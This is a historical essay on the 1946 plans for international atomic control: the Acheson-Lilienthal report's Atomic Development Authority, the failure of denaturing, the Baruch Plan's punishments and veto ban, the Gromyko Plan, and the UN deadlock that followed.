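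According to the chapter on early ideas about safeguards in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, inspectors would have to watch every stage of every route to a bomb. Experts estimated that a single diffusion plant, which pumps uranium gas through membranes, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. They would also have to know as much as the operators, because they could not look for a process whose principle they had never heard of.

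The consultants doubted that able people would become inspectors, because policing and auditing would give them "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". They thought Americans would resent, as much as anyone, large numbers of foreigners with special immunities asking questions in factories and mines. They also expected that sooner or later a government would bribe or threaten an inspector, or another government would accuse it of doing so.

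The Acheson-Lilienthal report gives most weight to the danger of rivalry between countries. If two countries run plutonium reactors for electricity and promise not to build bombs, each knows that the other could secretly break its promise and attack without warning. This fear gives each a reason to start secret work of its own. A treaty that left the reactors under national control would therefore encourage the cheating that its inspectors had to catch.

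### The plant itself as the alarm

The consultants proposed to take the dangerous work away from governments and give it to a single international body, the Atomic Development Authority. Nobody else could legally mine uranium or run a plutonium reactor. As they put it in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the mere opening of a mine by anyone else would then be a "red light", and nobody would have to wait for evidence that its owner meant to misuse the ore. Their reasoning runs as follows:

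1. Peaceful and military production share the same plants until a late stage.
2. If governments may own these plants, a violation consists in the owner's purpose, which inspectors cannot see.
3. Governments that fear each other's purposes have a reason to cheat.
4. If no government may own the plants, a violation consists in the existence of a plant, which inspectors can see.
5. An international owner has no national purpose to hide, so its plants give other countries less to fear.

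The fourth step does not by itself require an international owner. If every country banned such plants, an illegal one would be just as clear a warning. The consultants knew that some responsible people wanted to forbid further research altogether. They answered that no police force could suppress curiosity, and that a ban would give up electric power and new tools for medicine. It would also leave the inspectors ignorant, whereas an agency that designed and ran plants itself would hear of new methods first and would attract scientists who would never join a police force.

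The fourth step also depends on somebody finding the plant. A law against national reactors removes the excuse for having one, but it does not reveal a hidden one. The report is not quite consistent about whether a country could hide a bomb programme. Early on, it did not rule out hiding even a vast one. Later it argued that a programme large enough to be a threat would involve so many difficult undertakings that it "should be impossible to hide".

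Under the fifth step, governments would still compete, but over who staffed the Authority and where it built. The consultants wanted it to recruit from many countries and to answer to an organ of the United Nations, perhaps the Security Council. They said much less about who would respond to a warning of a violation. Nuclear Policy 101 describes the plan as relying on other countries' willingness to go to war, a gap that Baruch tried to fill.

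### Safe and dangerous activities

The plan had to separate the activities the Authority would monopolise from those it would leave to others. The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing fissile material, and turning that material into a weapon. A plant counted as dangerous even if its owner would first have to alter it slightly. An activity was safe if little or no supervision was enough to ensure that it could not contribute to a weapon, whatever its operator intended.

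| Activity | Who could carry it out | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | The Authority alone | Supplies the raw material |
| Enriching uranium | The Authority alone | Produces fissile material |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and extracting the plutonium | The Authority alone | Produces fissile material, with power as a by-product |
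| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority alone | Leads to weapons |
| Using radioactive tracers, atoms that researchers can follow through a body or a chemical process | Anyone | No use in a bomb |
| Running small research reactors on denatured fuel | Countries, under licence | Too little material, and of the wrong kind |
| Running power reactors of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts on denatured fuel | Countries, under licence and some supervision | Diversion would be slow and conspicuous |

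Denaturing meant mixing fissile material with another isotope in the hope of making it useless for bombs but still usable in reactors. Most of the activities the report listed as safe depended on denaturing.

The consultants admitted that the power reactors were a marginal case for the safe list. To make bombs from one, a country would have to shut it down, clean the intensely radioactive waste out of the fuel, remove the denaturing isotope and build weapon plants. They thought this would take two or three years and yield a small number of weapons. They still wanted the reactors on the list because otherwise national governments and private companies would have no part in producing atomic power.

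Safe reactors would need fuel made in dangerous ones, which the Authority would run itself. The consultants calculated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor required about one kilowatt from a dangerous one, so about half of the world's atomic power would remain an international monopoly. Licensed power stations would also have to wait several years while the Authority built up a stock of fuel.

New discoveries could make a safe activity dangerous, so the consultants wanted the Authority to continually re-examine which activities counted as safe. They did not say how the Authority would take back a reactor that a country had come to rely on, but they listed this among the questions a charter would have to answer.

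### How the Authority would work

The Authority's first task was to gain control of the world's uranium and thorium. It would own or lease the deposits wherever these occurred in useful quantities. It would also survey the world for new deposits, mine the ore, run the refineries, own the stockpiles, and sell by-products such as vanadium and radium through ordinary commercial channels.

The authority would also take over the production plants, including Oak Ridge and the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State, and build more elsewhere. Its reactors would generate power as they made plutonium, and it would hand over the electricity or steam at the plant for the host country to distribute as it chose. Its researchers would study reactor design, ore extraction and atomic explosives. The consultants included explosives because they thought that ignorance of what a bomb could do was dangerous,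 and that leaving the research to rival governments would be worse than giving it to an international agency.

The Authority would license the safe activities and keep ownership of the fuel. A government that wanted a reactor would submit its design to the Authority's engineers. They would suggest improvements and check that nobody could easily convert the reactor to dangerous uses, for instance by making sure it had no place to insert uranium or thorium. The Authority would then lease the government denatured fuel and replace it as the reactor used it up. The lease would give the Authority's staff a right to enter the building. They would come mainly as engineers offering advice, and the consultants expected them to learn more that way than official inspectors could.

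The consultants suggested that countries might bid for the licensed power stations. Countries short of coal, oil and water power would offer more than those with plenty, so the stations would go where they saved the most conventional fuel. The Authority would use a different rule to place its own plants, because their location affected the balance of power.

If the Authority suspected illegal work in a place it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court. If the court found the evidence adequate, it could ask the country to let the Authority's staff in. The consultants thought this would intrude little enough on national sovereignty to be practical, but admitted it raised many unanswered questions.

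### Spreading the plants among countries

The consultants assumed that the Authority might collapse, or that a government might send soldiers into its plants. An international guard could not stop the host country's army and would be "little more than a token". The Authority would therefore spread its mines, stocks and plants among countries to maintain what the consultants called a strategic balance. If one country seized the plants on its territory, its rivals could take over the plants on theirs and would start the arms race from a similar position.

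This arrangement also answered a likely Soviet complaint. In 1946 every large atomic plant was in the United States, so other countries had to trust American intentions or build their own plants in secret. The Acheson-Lilienthal report said they would feel safer only when the Authority had put similar plants within their borders. Americans would therefore have to accept that an international body would eventually build reactors and enrichment plants in the Soviet Union.

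Spreading the plants would work only if other nations had time to respond to a seizure. The charter would therefore require the Authority to keep stocks of bomb material as small as good engineering allowed, to store the material denatured or at low concentration where possible, and to use designs that were hard to convert. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, in its chapter on the Authority's policies, estimated that a country would need "a year or more" after a seizure to make enough weapons to influence the outcome of a war.

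That forecast is for a militarily important stockpile, and a first bomb could come much sooner. Even a few bombs might have mattered a great deal, since the American stockpile was still very small. A government planning a seizure could also train bomb designers, build the workshops, and wait until the stocks on its territory were at their largest. Its rivals would start without such preparations, so having equal plants would not guarantee that they could build bombs as quickly.

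Balance also had a drawback that the consultants did not dwell on. The plan would have put every country that hosted a full set of plants perhaps a year from a stockpile, whereas under an American monopoly only one country could make bombs quickly. The consultants accepted this because they did not expect the monopoly to last, and thought that several countries a year away from bombs, in full view of each other, would be safer than several countries with bombs. That comparison is reasonable if the alternative was a general arms race, but it would have appealed much less to anyone who shared Groves's belief that the monopoly might last twenty years.

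The warning times depended heavily on what a country had to start with.

| Starting point | Time needed | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| The Authority's plants, after a seizure | A year or more for enough weapons to influence a war | Barnard and colleagues |
| Fuel from one licensed power reactor | Two or three years for a small number of weapons | Barnard and colleagues |
| Denatured material, with no plant to separate it | One to three years for a significant number of bombs | Twelve project scientists, April 1946 |
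| Denatured material, with a separation plant ready | Some months before significant production | Twelve project scientists, April 1946 |
| A small research reactor | Perhaps ten years or more for a single weapon | Nuclear Policy 101 |

### Why denaturing failed

Readers could not check the claim about denaturing because the method was secret. They learned only that denatured uranium-235 and plutonium "do not readily lend themselves to the making of atomic explosives" but still worked in reactors. Time magazine called this "cryptic" statement the "heart & soul" of the report and said the plan's effectiveness depended on it. *Controlling the Bomb*, a newspaper report of 30 March, also described the denaturing of material that the Authority would lease to science and industry.

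Denaturing relies on chemists being unable to separate two isotopes of the same element chemically. Anyone trying to use the mixture in a bomb would face different problems with uranium than with plutonium.

The natural way to denature uranium-235 is to dilute it with uranium-238. The diluted material cannot explode, but a country could enrich it again, and would need a smaller plant than the one at Oak Ridge because the Authority would already have done part of the enrichment. Denaturing therefore delays a country from making a bomb, and the length of the delay depends on whether the country has an enrichment plant.

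Fuel denatured with uranium-238 would produce some plutonium as the reactor ran, and a chemist could extract it. This contradicts the consultants' statement that safe power reactors would produce no new fissile material as long as nobody added uranium or thorium.

For plutonium, the diluting isotopes are plutonium-240 and plutonium-242, which build up when fuel stays in a reactor for a long time. According to Nuclear Policy 101, they can make up as much as 40% of the plutonium from a power reactor. They give off heat and stray neutrons. A stray neutron can start the chain reaction before the explosives have fully squeezed the plutonium, so the bomb blows apart early and releases less energy. This was a serious nuisance in the design of the Nagasaki bomb.

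Even a weakened bomb produces an atomic explosion, however, and better designs reduce the loss of power. Project scientists had already thought of hollow cores, and of cores suspended inside a gap so that the surrounding layers would strike them at higher speed. They judged these too risky for the first bombs, but the United States tested such improvements successfully in the late 1940s. A country could therefore make an effective weapon from the plutonium in ordinary power-reactor fuel without removing the other isotopes.

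The consultants had conceded part of this in March. They wrote that a country could remove the denaturing isotope with complex plants and considerable skill, and that future developments "which do not appear to be in principle impossible" might make denatured material usable without this step. But they also wrote that no known method could make an effective explosive from the material without first removing the isotope.

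The public argument that followed led Groves to call together twelve leading project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Thomas. On 9 April the State Department (1946) released their statement. The scientists wrote that no system based only on denaturing could be safe, and that the consultants had never claimed otherwise. They added that in some cases denaturing would not completely prevent a weapon but would make it much less effective. They still expected it to play "a helpful part" in the plan.

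The scientists blamed the trouble on public misunderstanding of facts that had to remain secret. Nuclear Policy 101 gives a less flattering account, in which the scientific advisers feared that the report had overstated the value of denaturing and insisted on a correction. There is some support for both accounts in the texts. The consultants had never presented denaturing as sufficient, but Oppenheimer and Thomas signed both documents, and the second is plainly more cautious about whether anyone could make a bomb from denatured material.

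The April statement also weakened the promise of a year's warning. The scientists advised against relying on denaturing to provide as much as a year's delay unless there was reasonable assurance that no separation plants existed. But the plan itself had the Authority put separation plants in several countries. A government that seized one of them, together with a stock of denatured uranium, could use the plant to undo the denaturing.

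The central argument survived the failure of denaturing, because the international monopoly on mines and enrichment plants did not depend on it. The failure did most damage to the part of the plan that allowed national atomic power. If a power reactor's fuel could be used in a bomb, the reactor belonged on the dangerous list, and the Authority would have had to run nearly the whole industry. Leaving the reactors in national hands would again have required inspectors to judge what a government meant to do with a legal plant.

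### Whether the Authority could control the ore

The plan started with ore because every route to a bomb started there. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* rests on the premise that nobody can make fissile material on a useful scale without uranium. The consultants firmly rejected a high official's reported prediction that atomic energy would soon come from common materials such as clay. They also proposed controlling thorium, because a country that obtained enough leaked uranium could use it to turn thorium into bomb material.

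This premise has held up well. The consultants thought nobody would reproduce fusion, the process that powers the sun, on earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States tested a hydrogen device in 1952. However, a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, so control of uranium would have covered hydrogen bombs too.

The geology in the Acheson-Lilienthal report has held up less well, because uranium was much easier to find than people believed in 1946. The report recognized that uranium was fairly abundant and that prospectors would find many new deposits, but it assumed, on expert advice, that rich ones formed only under very special conditions. If so, the Authority would have to survey and control only a limited number of areas, and would need less access as it ruled regions out.

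Groves had told Patterson in December 1945 that complete control of the world's supply was impossible, and three months later he signed the letter that recommended this plan. The two positions are compatible because he had been writing about a few governments buying up ore, whereas the Authority would have had the legal consent of every country that joined. With that consent, it could have owned the large, rich mines and made the others illegal. Poor ore would have remained, however, and a government that disregarded the cost, as Stalin's later did, could still have used it. Uranium can also occur with other valuable minerals, such as vanadium, so a mine could have both a legal purpose and an illegal one.

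Control of ore would therefore probably have been better at limiting the size and speed of a secret programme than at ruling one out. The consultants hoped that good control of raw materials would spare the Authority almost every other kind of large-scale inspection. The more ore escaped control, the more the Authority would have had to search for hidden factories, and the closer the plan would have come to the inspection system that the consultants had rejected. Even the survey of raw materials required every country, including the Soviet Union, to admit foreign geologists, and to readmit them whenever new knowledge gave a reason to look again.

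### The bombs that already existed

Once the plan was in full operation, no country would legally own atomic weapons. The consultants did not say when the United States would give up its weapons or what would become of them. They listed the bombs among American assets, along with the ore, plants, fissile material and Los Alamos. They wrote that negotiators would have to schedule carefully what would stop and what would pass to the Authority.

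Acheson's committee made the gap more obvious. In its covering letter, the committee stressed that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when it proposed the plan, or even when the Authority began work. The United States would have to stop eventually, but its government would decide when, based on its own security. The consultants assured readers that if the effort collapsed during the transition, the United States would still be in a favourable position with regard to atomic weapons.

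This was sensible advice to an American government that had to win support at home. But Soviet readers could see that the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, was reserving the right to make more while an international agency surveyed Soviet uranium. The consultants treated the timetable as a separate matter, arguing that it would affect whether governments accepted the plan but not whether the plan would work.

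### A basis for negotiation

The report's supporters could answer many of these objections by pointing to its purpose. The consultants offered it "not as a final plan, but as a place to begin", and Byrnes wrote in his foreword that he was publishing it as a basis for discussion, not as a statement of policy. The consultants left open how to compensate mine owners, which mines to work first, how to price the power and which countries would get plants, because they thought other governments should help decide. A detailed American charter would have looked like an ultimatum. The consultants also asked doubters to name a tolerable alternative, and said they had found none.

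This defence works well for prices, compensation and the wording of a charter, which diplomats settle by bargaining, but less well for denaturing. Negotiators could not bargain over the behaviour of plutonium-240 and would have had to redraw the line between safe and dangerous reactors as soon as they learned the facts.

The defence is only half convincing on the existing bombs. A first draft could reasonably leave their fate to the negotiators, and the consultants said the timing would depend on how seriously the other governments took part. But a starting point shapes a negotiation, and by March 1946 the Americans had worked out in some detail what every country would hand over to the Authority without telling the others when the United States would stop making bombs. Publication also made it harder to treat the report as a draft. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present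 the American proposals at the United Nations, resented its release because people might think that it was settled policy and that he was only a messenger.

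## Punishment and the veto in the Baruch Plan

Truman named Baruch as the American representative on the UNAEC on 18 March 1946, ten days before the State Department released the consultants' report. Baruch was 75, had made a fortune in finance and had advised presidents of both parties. Congress was nervous about giving away atomic information, and Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the House of Representatives, suggests that the administration hoped Baruch's standing would give it more room to negotiate. After Baruch pledged in writing that there would be no treaty and no disclosures without safeguards, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing.

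Baruch chose his own advisers, including the bankers John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt and the mining engineer Fred Searls. He asked Acheson's committee and its consultants to stay on, but they declined, partly because they wanted to be free to criticise him. Hancock did not regret their decision, since he thought that scientists were unbending in their own field and carried "their inelasticity" into politics. As a result, most of the people who negotiated the plan had not designed it.

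### What Baruch changed

Baruch presented the American proposals at the UNAEC's first meeting on 14 June. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept most of the consultants' design for an Atomic Development Authority. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing bombs under the terms of the treaty, and give the Authority full information about producing atomic energy.

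Baruch's main addition was a demand for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of any country that broke the agreement, with the penalties fixed in advance by the treaty. Since any permanent member of the Security Council could have used its veto to protect itself or an ally, he proposed that no country should have a veto over the punishment of atomic violations. He stressed that he was concerned with the veto only as it affected this problem.

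He also left more room for private business. Zaidi and Dafoe write that he gave private industry the mining and refining that the consultants had reserved for the Authority. His speech is less definite. He said the Authority should bring uranium and thorium "under its dominion", but that the form of control would depend on the deposit. He also wanted as little interference as possible with existing private, corporate and state arrangements. A mining company could have read this as permission to keep its mines under licence.

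This change attracted much less attention than the veto, but it weakened the plan's means of detecting violations. If private companies could mine uranium legally, the existence of a mine would no longer be a warning sign, and someone would have to check where the ore went. Baruch repeated the consultants' argument that a mine would itself be a warning, without explaining how this would apply to a licensed mine. Acheson thought that international operation was essential at every step from mining to the use of the fissile material, and would be worthless if limited to one or two steps.

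### Who would punish a violator, and with what

Baruch listed five offences. A country would commit an international crime if it:

- possessed or used an atomic bomb;
- possessed or separated material suitable for one;
- seized a plant that the Authority owned or licensed;
- wilfully interfered with the Authority's work;
- ran a dangerous project without a licence.

The Authority's own staff would detect most violations while running plants and surveying ore. In a memorandum of 12 July, which Wu summarises, the American delegation explained that the Authority would deal with minor breaches itself, and that the Security Council could enforce the Authority's decisions as procedural matters, to which the veto did not apply. The Council would decide how to respond to serious violations, including all five on Baruch's list, and no member could veto its decision.

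It was much less clear who would carry out the punishment. The UN had no army. The Charter provided for member states to put forces at the Security Council's disposal, but in December 1946 the General Assembly was still urging the Council to speed up the arrangements. In practice, the governments that had voted to punish a violator would have had to do it themselves.

Baruch also did not say what means would be used to punish violators. His speech called only for penalties "of as serious a nature as the nations may wish". He mentioned the Nuremberg trials, then under way, as a model for punishing individuals, but the Allies could try Germany's leaders only because they had already defeated and occupied Germany. Zaidi and Dafoe include atomic attack among the possible punishments. But once the plan was fully in effect, no country could legally have had atomic bombs, and the consultants had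 not envisaged an international stockpile.

That left conventional war. During the drafting of the Acheson-Lilienthal report, one member of the group had imagined a country, Ruritania, sending soldiers to seize an atomic plant on its territory. Ruritania would need about a year to make a bomb, and in that time the other countries would declare war and attack the plant first. This was plausible against a small country, but to do the same to the Soviet Union, the United States would have needed a very large army, and it was disbanding the one it had. By April 1946 the Army had discharged nearly seven million people, and by the end of June it had about 1.4 million left.

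### Baruch's case for penalties

Baruch thought a treaty without penalties would be worthless because simple renunciation had failed before and no country would give up "winning weapons" in return for words. He also warned that "the bomb does not wait upon debate." A country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb in twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. That warning time would be useless if the Security Council spent it arguing or if one member could veto any action.

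Baruch had made the same case in private that spring, against almost everyone he consulted. Acheson's committee and the consultants unanimously opposed writing sanctions into the plan, apparently because they thought sanctions could not work in the political conditions then. Lilienthal conceded that the plan was only a warning device, but he and Acheson answered that absolute security was unattainable. Baruch also asked the service chiefs. Generals Eisenhower and Spaatz and Admiral Nimitz replied, and only Spaatz supported the idea. Truman nevertheless approved the penalties and the ban on the veto.

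The ban on vetoes reversed American policy. When governments were drafting the UN Charter, the United States had insisted on a veto because it would not let other countries order its forces into action, and officials doubted that Congress would agree to such an arrangement. Baruch was now offering to give up that protection in atomic matters. The Spectator (1946), a British weekly, praised the Americans for setting an example by accepting limits on their own rights.

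Baruch's own side was unsure that Americans would punish a violation. In *Memorandum of Conversation*, Hancock described a talk on 5 April with Oppenheimer, who had great faith that America would respond quickly, but Hancock did not share it. He wrote that everyone had known before the war that Germany and Japan were rearming, and he doubted that the United States would have fought even if it had been told officially. He thought that an atomic attack on a country merely for breaking the rules would severely strain the "moral fibre of America", and called this the crux of the issue.

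Hancock's doubt helps to explain why Baruch wanted the treaty to set the punishment in advance, since a government that has already promised to act may find it harder to ignore a violation. But it also shows the weakness of his solution, because abolishing the veto would have stopped the Soviet Union from blocking a decision to fight but would not have made Americans, or anyone else, willing to carry it out.

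### Acheson's reply

Acheson set out the case against Baruch on 2 November 1946, in a three-hour talk with John Ross, an adviser to the American delegation at the General Assembly. According to Ross's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Acheson said that no marshal or sheriff could automatically enforce the law against a state, and that no sanction was automatic.

He added that everyone in the United States had the same possible violator in mind, the Soviet Union. If it broke the treaty, he argued, the world would divide almost immediately into Soviet and American blocs of roughly equal power, and there would be war. The treaty's voting rules would make no difference. The real question was whether governments would act, so he called talk of enforcement "paper talk". The columnist Walter Lippmann also argued that a violation by a great power would mean war regardless of the voting rule.

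Acheson compared atomic control with the control of opium. A government can punish a smuggler, but the violators of an atomic treaty would be states, and states would hardly police themselves. He still wanted the treaty to have an enforcement system, but one on which nobody relied too heavily. He thought Baruch had distracted attention from the difficult problem of control by turning to an insoluble one. Even Baruch's staff had begun to have doubts. Acheson said that one of them, Herbert Swope, was sick of the whole subject, and that others were looking for a way out through Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a country's right to defend itself.

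Article 51 was a more practical basis for enforcement than a vote, because no permanent member can veto another country's self-defence. The American memorandum of July had already suggested that the treaty might define "armed attack" to include some of the steps leading up to one. Under such a definition, a country that saw its neighbour seize a plutonium plant could have acted lawfully at once, with any allies willing to help. The Soviet Union could have kept its veto in the Council, but could not have used it to prevent this.

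Acheson was surely right about a Soviet violation, which was the case that worried Baruch. But Baruch could have replied that not every violator would be a great power and not every punishment would be a war. The voting rule did matter in such cases, because the Security Council can also order economic sanctions, and a veto could have protected a small Soviet ally from them.

### Why the Soviet Union cared about the veto

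Even if the veto was useless in a war, the Soviet Union defended it stubbornly because it expected to lose almost every vote. The UNAEC had twelve members: Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, China, Egypt, France, Mexico, the Netherlands, Poland, the Soviet Union and the United States. China's government was then the anti-communist one that the United States supported, and only Poland could be expected to side with Moscow. When the General Assembly voted on the American approach in 1948, forty countries were in favour and six against.

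Baruch's rule applied equally to all five permanent members, but only the Soviet Union was likely to need a veto. His list of crimes made the rule worse from the Soviet point of view. The fourth crime, wilful interference with the Authority's work, could have covered a Soviet official who turned foreign geologists away from a closed region during the uranium survey. A majority made up largely of American allies would have decided whether that was a crime and how to respond. The American bloc could have gone to war without such a vote, but with one it would have been enforcing international law against a state found guilty of a crime.

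The veto also protected the Soviet Union on matters unrelated to atomic energy. Soviet delegates had already used it often, and during the UNAEC talks another country's delegation asked the General Assembly to investigate whether they were abusing it. The American delegation argued that its proposal left the Charter intact because countries could choose whether to sign the treaty. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a State Department official whom Wu quotes, accepted the legal point but thought that Moscow saw the proposal as an attack on the basis of the whole postwar settlement.

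The ban on the veto thus required the Soviet Union to give up a good deal for very little American gain. Bechhoefer concluded that Baruch had let the Soviets reject the plan "for the wrong reason". They could defend their Charter right to a veto without having to say how much inspection they would accept.

### The Gromyko Plan

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, answered on 19 June with a proposal that reversed the order of steps in the American plan. Countries would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and within three months they would destroy any they had. Violations would be crimes against humanity, and each country would pass its own laws to punish them. Gromyko also proposed two committees, one to arrange the exchange of scientific information and the other to study how to ensure that countries kept to the ban, including by sanctions. The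 Security Council would oversee both, and its permanent members would keep their veto.

There was a reasonable case for starting with a ban. The only atomic bombs were American, so a ban would have removed the one atomic threat that already existed, whereas Baruch was guarding against future ones. There was also a precedent for a ban without enforcement. As Summerscales (2026) points out in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons but had no enforcement mechanism, and the major powers largely refrained from using them in the Second World War. Such a convention would have been quick to write, and a government could have signed it without admitting foreign inspectors or giving up control of its mines.

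The Geneva Protocol had not stopped countries from owning chemical weapons, so each could retaliate and did not have to trust the others completely. Gromyko, by contrast, wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone had agreed how to check that other countries were not making them. His penalties would have worked against a scientist or general who built a bomb without permission, but not against a government that ordered one, because that government would have been in charge of the prosecution.

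| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who detects a violation | The Authority | The Authority | For a committee to work out |
| Who judges it | Mostly left open | The Security Council, with no veto | Each country under its own laws; the Security Council, with the veto |
| Who punishes it | Other governments, if they choose | Governments acting on the Council's decision | The violator's own government |
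| With what | Probably war, though the report does not discuss it | Penalties fixed in the treaty, up to war | Criminal penalties; other sanctions for later study |

The historian Joseph Nogee, whom Wu quotes, thought Gromyko had offered a few principles and "no plan at all", because he was deliberately vague about international control. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians doubt Moscow expected the Americans to accept. The American government did not explore the proposal. When reporters asked Truman about it the next day, he said he endorsed Baruch's plan, "including all the provisions which are in it" (Truman Library, 1946).

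### The talks and the December vote

Baruch had offered his speech as a basis for discussion, but neither side moved far from its first position. On 12 July the Australian chairman of a subcommittee reported three unresolved questions: whether to ban atomic weapons separately or as part of a wider system, what the controls should be, and how they should relate to the UN. On 24 July Gromyko told the main negotiating committee that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

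The committee then asked the delegations' scientists whether effective control was possible. The scientists met almost daily in August and kept strictly to technical questions. They reported finding no basis in the available facts "for supposing that effective control is not technologically feasible". The Soviet scientist voted for the report, with the reservation that its conclusions were hypothetical because the information was incomplete. This was the closest the two sides came to agreement, and they reached it by leaving out inspection rights, punishment and the veto.

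By late October Baruch wanted to force a vote. Acheson doubted that Baruch had the ten votes he was counting on, and had definite information that the British disagreed with him. But Acheson and his colleagues decided to let Baruch go ahead, provided he presented the vote as a review of progress, not a final break. According to *Memorandum of Conversation* (Lindsay, 1946), Acheson saw Truman on the morning of 8 November, and the president was writing to Baruch to confirm the plan. Five days later the UNAEC resolved to report to the Security Council by 31 December, when some of its members would change.

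The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) records that Baruch's delegation presented its findings and recommendations on 5 December, and that on 20 December the UNAEC approved the principles behind them and told a committee to draft the text. Gromyko's delegation took no further part in the drafting. The Polish delegate thought it pointless to pass any report until the permanent members agreed on the principles. The remaining delegates could not agree on the words "by veto or otherwise" in the clause that denied violators any legal protection. Since the Soviet delegate was not taking part, the objection must have come from another government.

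The UNAEC adopted the report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Accounts differ on which body voted and when. Zaidi and Dafoe place the vote in the Security Council, but the UN record shows that the document was the UNAEC's report to the Council. A press report of 30 December in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* also attributes the vote to the UNAEC. The U.S. Department of Energy's *International Control* dates the vote to 31 December, which is the date on the report itself.

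The UNAEC had no veto and decided by simple majority, so the Soviet Union did not block the report by abstaining and could not have blocked it by voting against. Baruch won under the kind of rule he wanted for punishing violations, but the victory did not help him because a treaty on atomic weapons was of little use without the Soviet Union. The report also left much of the treaty unwritten, including the Authority's detailed powers, its finances and staff, its relations with the UN, and the transition to full control.

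### Deadlock

Baruch left his post on 4 January 1947, and in March the Security Council sent the problem back to the UNAEC. The Soviet Union proposed twelve amendments to the report. One would have let the control body decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Bechhoefer thought that the Americans should have asked which cases these were, because the argument would then have shifted from the veto to the powers of the control body, a much less sensitive subject. Wu blames Baruch's firmness for the missed opportunity. Baruch had resigned by then, but his successors were defending a position that he had made hard to abandon.

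In September the UNAEC adopted a second report, again with ten votes in favour. This time the Soviet Union voted against it and only Poland abstained. The Security Council, busy with Palestine and Kashmir, did not discuss it. In its third report, in May 1948, the UNAEC admitted that it had reached an impasse and asked to suspend its work. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving all three reports.

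The General Assembly insisted that the talks continue and asked the six governments that had sponsored the UNAEC to find out whether any basis for agreement existed. The Soviet position had shifted a little. According to a 1949 parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand, Soviet delegates now offered to let the weapons ban and the control system take effect simultaneously. But the majority had long since stopped believing that the Soviets meant the same thing by "control" as they did. The Assembly suspended the UNAEC's work in November 1949, two months after Truman announced the first Soviet test, and dissolved it in January 1952.

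### Caution or propaganda

Historians disagree about whether Baruch wanted an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Shane Maddock's suggestion that Baruch may have designed the plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy", knowing that the Soviets would refuse. According to Summerscales, Oppenheimer called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Baruch's push for a vote that could not produce a treaty fits this reading. So does Truman's claim, in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, that the ten-to-nothing vote was a tribute to the fairness of the American proposal.

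Baruch's private statements that spring suggest otherwise. He urged Byrnes to let him negotiate the abolition of all major weapons, arguing that no plan for atomic energy alone could guarantee safety. Byrnes refused, and a senator told Baruch to "stick to his knitting". Wu suggests that Baruch then tried to make the atomic plan as secure as he could because it was all he had left. He argued for penalties in closed meetings, with no foreign audience to impress, and kept insisting on them against the advice of most of the people he consulted.

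Baruch's expectation of a refusal does not prove bad faith either. In April, Oppenheimer had told Baruch's delegation that the proposed system was entirely incompatible with the Soviet one. He still advised making an honourable proposal, to find out whether the Soviets had the will to cooperate.

Zaidi and Dafoe offer an explanation that fits both sets of evidence. Baruch and his associates believed that their plan was the most the United States could safely offer, and that if it failed the country would still dominate atomic weapons for decades. A negotiator who believes both things has no reason to compromise, however sincere he is. Once the Soviets had refused, Baruch could also use their refusal against them without losing anything, and he did so from October.

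## The order of concessions and the problem of inspection

Most of the public argument in 1946 was about the veto, but the United States and the Soviet Union were just as far apart on who should act first. The United States wanted a working control system before it gave up its bombs, and the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before any control system began. Wu cites Bechhoefer's view that this was "perhaps the most fundamental divergence" between the Soviet and Western positions.

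### The timetables of November and December 1945

Bush wrote the first detailed American timetable, in a memorandum of 5 November 1945. As Zaidi and Dafoe summarise it, countries would first share basic science through a UN agency. They would then admit UN inspectors and gradually exchange information about ore and plants, ending with the most secret know-how. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful use only after these steps.

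This left the question of what to do with the bombs in the meantime. In *Supplementing Memorandum of November 5*, Bush and Groves (1945) tentatively suggested that the United States keep making fissile material but announce, at a suitable point in the talks, that it was storing the material as metal bars and not assembling it into bombs. Later it would use the bars as fuel for power stations. Inspectors could come and check once an international inspection system was working. The United States would give up little, since it could still turn the bars into bombs after a period of preparation. The American plans of 1946 did not include this offer.

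On 15 November Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, issued a joint declaration. They offered to exchange basic science with any country that fully reciprocated, but would share practical information only when there were enforceable safeguards against its use in weapons. They also proposed that a UN commission work in stages, each of which would build confidence before the next began. It would start with science and then establish in full what raw materials every country had. The proposal that countries disclose their raw materials early therefore predates both the Acheson-Lilienthal report and Baruch's plan.

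For the Moscow conference of foreign ministers that December, the State Department officials Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky adapted Bush's plan. Their one important change was to let a stage begin before the previous one was complete. Overlapping stages would have shortened the time the Soviet Union had to wait for something useful. They would also have allowed the United States to disclose information before it had tested the safeguards, which alarmed several senators.

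Zaidi and Dafoe write that Byrnes presented this plan in Moscow. The minutes of the conference record a narrower discussion about creating a UN commission. According to a British cable, *Addison to Commonwealth Government* (Addison, 1945), the Americans wanted the commission to answer to the General Assembly. The State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes, Sixth Formal Session* (1945) include a draft by Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, that accepted the commission but placed it under the Security Council.

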